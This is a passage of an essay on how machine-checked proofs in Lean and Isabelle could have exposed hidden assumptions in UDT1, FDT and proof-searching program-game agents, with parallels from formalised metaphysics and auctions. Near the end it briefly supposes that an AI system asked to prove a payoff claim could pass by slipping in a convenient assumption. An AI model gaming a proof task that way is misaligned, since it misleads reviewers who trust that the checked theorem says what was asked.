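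Fallenstein and Soares benefited from a similar comparison when their program disagreed with their whiteboard proof. The method is less reliable when the two versions come from people who think alike. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. They ran each program on a million test cases and found that several programs failed on the same case far more often than chance would predict. Programmers can also share habits. If two of them build an agent for the five-and-ten problem, and both list the $10 bill first and try payoffs from 0 upwards, both agents take the $5 bill and comparing them reveals no discrepancy.

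## Would machine-checked proofs have exposed the gaps?

A proof can cover every case, whereas running a program tests only the cases someone thought to run. A proof assistant is software that checks such proofs. The user writes definitions, a theorem about them and a proof in a formal language. A small core program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the definitions and a few built-in axioms. Lean, Isabelle, Agda, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq) all work roughly this way.

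The kernel can't check whether the definitions mean what their author intended. If someone defines "best payoff" as "a payoff of at least zero", the kernel will accept a proof that UDT1 gets the best payoff in Dai's game. Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013), in *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, leave it to people to make sure that the formal definitions match the designer's intuition.

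### Stating a claim about UDT1

Suppose that in 2009 someone had wanted to prove that UDT1 gets the best total payoff, $20, in the game with two copies and two letters. In Lean, the claim could look like this:

```
inductive Letter | A | B deriving DecidableEq
inductive Copy | one | two
open Letter Copy

def total (x y : Letter) : Nat := if x = y then 0 else 20

-- m c x: percentage chance that the answers differ if copy c answers x
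-- tie c: what copy c answers if both letters are worth the same
def udt1 (m : Copy → Letter → Nat) (tie : Copy → Letter)
    (c : Copy) : Letter :=
  if m c A > m c B then A
  else if m c B > m c A then B
  else tie c

theorem best_total (m : Copy → Letter → Nat) (tie : Copy → Letter) :
    total (udt1 m tie one) (udt1 m tie two) = 20 := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks a missing proof. Lean accepts the definition of `udt1` only if it returns a letter in every case, including when both letters are worth the same. Dai's post defines neither a mathematical intuition module nor a tie rule, so the natural solution is to make both inputs, `m` and `tie`. The theorem then covers every module and every tie rule.

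That theorem is false. If `m` is always 50 and `tie` is always A, both copies answer A and the total is 0, so nobody can replace the `sorry` with a proof. Anyone who tries will split the problem into cases and get stuck on one, such as "both copies expect to do better with A", where they would have to show that 0 equals 20.

Extra assumptions make the theorem provable. We could assume that each copy's module rates the two letters equally and that the copies break ties differently. Alternatively, we could assume that the module favours A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, as McAllister's did. Either way, the assumption becomes part of the theorem, where readers can see it.

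Lean would also have clarified the argument between McAllister and Nesov, because anyone stating the claim in Lean has to specify whether UDT1 wins with some module or with every module. Lean would accept a proof of the first version but not of the second.

But a formaliser could still have missed the bug. Someone who translated Dai's informal description of UDT1 into Lean would have defined an agent that chooses a policy, which is UDT1.1. The $20 theorem is true of that agent if its tie rule ignores the input, so Lean would have accepted the proof even though the theorem was labelled as being about UDT1.

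Someone also had to invent the two-copy game before anyone could state this theorem. Dai's more general assumption, that UDT1 always returns what the best policy would assign to its input, can be stated without the game. To prove it for all problems, he would have needed a fact about what the agent returns on other inputs, and his definitions don't provide one. Some proof assistants can search for counterexamples. Isabelle does this with a tool called Nitpick, which might have found the two-copy game because the game has only two inputs and two letters.

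### Two discoveries in metaphysics

Philosophers have already used such tools on arguments studied for decades. In 1970 Gödel wrote axioms from which he derived that a being with every "positive" property necessarily exists. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave these axioms to the automated prover LEO-II, which found that they contradict one another. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) explain in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* that a version by the logician Dana Scott is consistent.

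The difference is one clause. For Gödel, a property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has. Scott added that the thing must have the essence itself. Without that clause, the axioms lead to a contradiction:

1. Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from itself trivially implies every other property. By Gödel's definition, it is an essence of everything.
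2. Gödel defines a thing as existing necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.
3. His axioms imply that necessary existence is a positive property, and that for every positive property there could be something that has it.
4. So there could be something that exists necessarily. But then something would have to be different from itself, which is impossible.

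Many readers would assume Scott's clause without noticing, since it seems odd for a thing to lack its own essence, but a prover uses only the written definition.

A proof assistant that only checked Gödel's proof would have missed the contradiction in his axioms, because contradictory axioms prove everything. It would have accepted both his theorem and a proof that no God-like being exists. The same could happen with UDT1. Suppose a formaliser assumes that both copies answer alike, because they run the same code, and also that each copy's module correctly predicts that the other will answer differently. Each assumption has some appeal, but together they prove both that the copies get $20 and that they get nothing. The usual safeguard is to give at least one example that satisfies all the assumptions.

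The other discovery concerns the philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, in which an object can have a property in two ways, by encoding it or by exemplifying it. Sherlock Holmes encodes being a detective because the stories describe him as one, but only real detectives exemplify it. For any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet the condition.

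Philosophers knew before the computer work that this principle can lead to a paradox. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify, and let *a* be the abstract object that encodes only K. If *a* exemplifies K, then it encodes some property it doesn't exemplify. K is the only property it encodes, so *a* doesn't exemplify K. If *a* doesn't exemplify K, then it exemplifies every property it encodes, including K. Zalta's theory avoided the paradox with a grammatical rule under which the expression for K didn't name a property.

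Daniel Kirchner then translated the theory into Isabelle. In *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (2017), he, Benzmüller and Zalta report that early experiments brought the paradox back. Despite the rule that had protected the theory, the paradox returns if one simply adds the ordinary logic of complex terms, such as "the x that is F", to the theory's principle about which relations exist. They call this discovery the highlight of their project, and they used the Isabelle version to test possible repairs.

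The project also showed how a formal version can mislead. Kirchner represented abstract objects in Isabelle as sets of properties, and some statements that are true of those sets don't follow from Zalta's axioms. Kirchner and his co-authors call such statements "artifactual theorems". To exclude them, he derived the theory's own axioms and rules from the model and allowed proofs to use only those. A formal version of FDT would need similar care, because a result might depend on how someone represented graphs or programs.

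Provers have also found smaller mistakes. With Prover9, Branden Fitelson and Zalta found an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that an earlier paper had left as an exercise. In another case, Prover9 showed that one of the three premises in a reconstruction of Anselm's argument for God's existence was enough to prove the conclusion. A prover can therefore reveal both missing assumptions and unnecessary ones.

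### Auctions and their tie rules

The closest parallel to undeclared parameters comes from economics, where Caminati and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that a type of auction produces exactly one outcome for every valid set of bids. Their proof is similar to the test with two programmers, because if a rule allowed two outcomes, two auction houses could follow it with the same bids and sell to different people.

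In their auction, people bid on combinations of goods, and the seller chooses the allocation with the highest total bids. Ties are common. In one example, bidder 1 offers 2 for items A and B together, while bidders 2 and 3 each offer 2 for either item. The total is highest when bidders 2 and 3 get one item each, which can happen in two ways. Under the auction's pricing rule, nobody pays anything in either case, so the tie rule decides only who gets which item.

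A typical tie rule gives each bidder a random number for every possible bundle of goods and picks the tied allocation with the highest sum. Random numbers on a real computer could tie again, so this rule needs a further tie rule. The Isabelle proof requires only that the tie rule be a function, meaning that it always picks the same single allocation from the same tied set. The theorem guarantees that such a rule exists but doesn't specify which one, so two auction houses could both satisfy it and still give item A to different bidders.

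A similar theorem would not have helped with UDT1. Once `m` and `tie` are inputs, `udt1` obviously returns exactly one letter for each copy, but the copies can still get nothing, so the useful theorem is the one about the payoff.

Caminati and colleagues wrote each definition twice, once as in a textbook and once as an algorithm that Isabelle could turn into working code. In 2013 they were still proving that the two versions agreed. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that Isabelle later confirmed the agreement. Trying to prove that two versions of UDT1 agreed would have exposed Dai's bug, because the version based on his informal description would choose a policy and the one based on his formula would choose an action.

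They were modest about what their method could achieve. They knew of no well-known errors in the hand-written theorems of auction theory, and they noted that the most prominent auction failures often came from the surrounding economic conditions. In some auctions, for instance, bidders could threaten one another or publicly seek to collude, which a proof about how the auction handles bids doesn't prevent.

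### What researchers have formalised

Some of the logic behind the proof-based agents has been available in proof assistants for years. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Fallenstein formalised several versions of Löb's theorem in Agda in 2016. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022), in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, built a prover for GL, the provability logic in which modal UDT is written. Given a formula, it returns either a theorem checked by the HOL Light kernel or a model in which the formula is false. The Haskell evaluator for modal agents calculates similar facts, but its users have to trust its code.

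A theorem by Robert Solovay links GL to real proofs in PA. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, describe a full proof of it in Lean and know of no earlier one in any proof assistant. They also proved Gödel's incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic. Computer proofs of the first incompleteness theorem go back to 1986, but one earlier treatment of the second assumed several of the facts it needed as axioms, and another used finite sets instead of arithmetic.

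Formal work on decision theory itself has mostly covered older results. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains Lean proofs of Robert Aumann's theorem that people with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly disagree about a probability. The accompanying paper has "assumption accounting" in its title.

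Program games have received the most attention. According to Duclaux and colleagues, a Lean library by A. M. Berns formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, with no limit on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper, formalises nine programs that search for proofs about each other, with hand-written proofs of how they play. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* uses Lean for a commitment device meant for agents that can't read each other's code.

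No formalisation of UDT or FDT themselves seems to have appeared in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq by late 2026. One may exist in a code library without a paper. Berns's collection *Formalized agent foundations*, for example, is named after a field that includes both theories.

### Choices that appeared in the formal version

Duclaux and colleagues provide the best evidence of what happens when someone formalises work from this research community. Critch and colleagues had described programs that search for proofs up to a certain length, but they listed only some conditions the proof system should meet instead of specifying one. To define the programs in Lean, Duclaux and colleagues had to choose a proof system and a way to measure proof length.

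Their choice helped them settle the match between DUPOC, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. They designed the system so that "cooperate" and "defect" play symmetrical roles. The argument has three steps.

1. Take any proof in the system and swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. The result is a proof of the swapped statement, and it has the same length.
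2. Swapping the two words in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's code, and the statements they look for in this match are also swapped versions of each other. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DUPOC would have a proof that CUPOD cooperates, while CUPOD would actually defect. A sound system can't prove something false, so both searches fail. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

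The first step depends on details that nobody needed to mention when the argument was informal. The system has an axiom that the two actions stand for 0 and 1, without specifying which is which. Every symbol adds the same amount to a proof's length, and the names of programs also have to swap correctly. A system that wrote cooperation as 0 and defection as 1 wouldn't have this symmetry between the actions, so Duclaux and colleagues claim the result only for their system.

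They also corrected an error by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program called DIMCID and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If its search limit is large enough, it defects against everyone. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" also has a proof, because anything follows from a false supposition, and DIMCID defects when it finds that proof. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID does defect. This is a spurious proof like those in the five-and-ten problem, and specialists in this kind of reasoning missed it in their own paper.

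Duclaux and colleagues credit this correction to Löb's theorem and don't mention the proof assistant. Anyone with the theorem in mind could have found the error on paper, but nobody could have completed a Lean proof of the original claim. DIMCID was fully described, so the mistake was in a statement about the agent, and the agent didn't need to change.

In the formal version, they settled 69 of the 78 pairings among 12 programs. The other nine depend on the open question of whether the system can prove, in about *n* symbols, that no proof of length *n* derives a contradiction. For those pairings, their Lean theorems state what happens under each possible answer, and they label the answer they use in their simulations as a convention.

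The same open question affects PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that gives both of its searches the same length limit and has no stronger system, such as PA+1, to use for the second. Two copies of this version either both cooperate or both defect, depending on the answer.

### When AI systems write the proofs

In 2013, Caminati and colleagues described writing proofs for Isabelle as laborious work that required a deep understanding of the system. Saitou and Noguchi completed their main theorems between 2023 and 2025 without any AI-generated code. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues built on Saitou and Noguchi's library and produced about 159,000 lines of Lean in two months, most of it written by AI agents.

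More than half of those lines, about 96,000, prove one fact that the bounded version of Löb's theorem needs, which is a limit on how much work it takes the proof system to verify its own proofs. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it grows at most as a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that this weaker limit is enough. Most readers were happy to accept the original assumption, so few people would have written 96,000 lines by hand to replace it.

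Smaller projects have become fairly routine. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) describes how its author produced about 3,700 lines of Lean with Claude Opus 4.7, guiding the model's mathematics and reviewing its work. In Tau Ceti, a library of formal mathematics, people set and review the plans and AI systems write all the code. With so many machine-written proofs, the kernel also needs testing. A public benchmark of independent proof checkers went live in 2026, according to a timeline by the organisation behind Lean.

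A checked proof is equally reliable whether a person or a machine wrote it, but the kernel doesn't check whether the statement expresses what was intended. Duclaux and colleagues therefore designed the definitions and statements themselves and left most of the code to AI agents. They list ten definitions on which all their results rest, so a sceptical reader can focus on those and skip most of the 159,000 lines. Axiom Math likewise had people clean up its prover's output for Aumann's theorem.

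There is much less evidence on how often AI systems write formal statements that miss the intended meaning. *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, records 804 results with no missing proofs, yet its own notes list 19 that prove less than the result they are named after. The maintainers found and labelled these, so 19 in 804 isn't an error rate for AI, and the kernel would also accept an unlabelled case. An AI system asked to prove that UDT1 gets $20 could succeed by adding a convenient assumption about the module, and only someone who read the theorem would notice.

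### Which gaps would a checker have caught?

The table covers the main gaps from earlier sections. The middle column assumes that someone tried to prove the general claim that the theory's supporters believed or hoped was true.

| Gap | What the attempt would have exposed | What could still have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Action or policy in UDT1 | The chosen action need not belong to the best policy | A definition of UDT1.1 under the name UDT1 |
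| Tie rule in UDT1 | The copies get nothing under some rules | A theorem about one convenient rule |
| Order in which a proof-based agent tries payoffs | With some orders, the agent takes the $5 bill | A theorem about one safe order |
| Formal system for modal UDT | PA is too weak for some fair problems | A theorem that some system is strong enough, without naming it |
| Search limit for FairBot | Small limits lead to defection | A theorem about every "large enough" limit |
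| Starting beliefs of an updateless agent | Paying in counterfactual mugging requires a condition on the probability of tails | A theorem about a fair coin |
| Graph for FDT | The theory needs another input | A theorem for whichever graph the author drew |

A proof checker would have been most useful for the first two rows. The two-copy game needs no advanced mathematics, and Isabelle and Coq were already available in 2009. The proof-based agents would have been much harder to formalize. Slepnev's 2010 agent searches for proofs in PA, and a realistic formal version would have needed much of the groundwork that Saitou and Noguchi finished 14 or 15 years later. Fallenstein and Benson-Tilsen found the conditions for the third and fourth rows by trying to prove theorems on paper. A proof assistant would have made it harder to skip a condition, but most of the discovery came from attempting a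 proof.

Even the Lean proofs by Duclaux and colleagues don't always give a programmer a numerical search limit. As a practical first step, Levine suggests running a bounded search in a weak proof system for two specific agents and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

Starting beliefs and FDT's graph would have been the easiest gaps to miss. Lean would accept a proof that FDT takes one box given one graph and a proof that it takes both boxes given another. The two theorems don't conflict, because the graph is an input. To state that FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem without mentioning a graph, the author would first have to define a function that turns a description of the problem into a graph. Yudkowsky and Soares had already said that nobody knows how to do this.

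The question of what counts as the same function is worse, because a proof assistant has a built-in definition of equality. In Lean, two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. If a formaliser used this definition to decide where FDT's arrows go, the copy of the agent that prints opposite signs would count as a different function, and the agent would take both boxes. If the formaliser instead represented agents as code and compared the code, even two programs that always give the same answers could count as different. Lean would accept either version, and the choice would look like an ordinary decision about data types.
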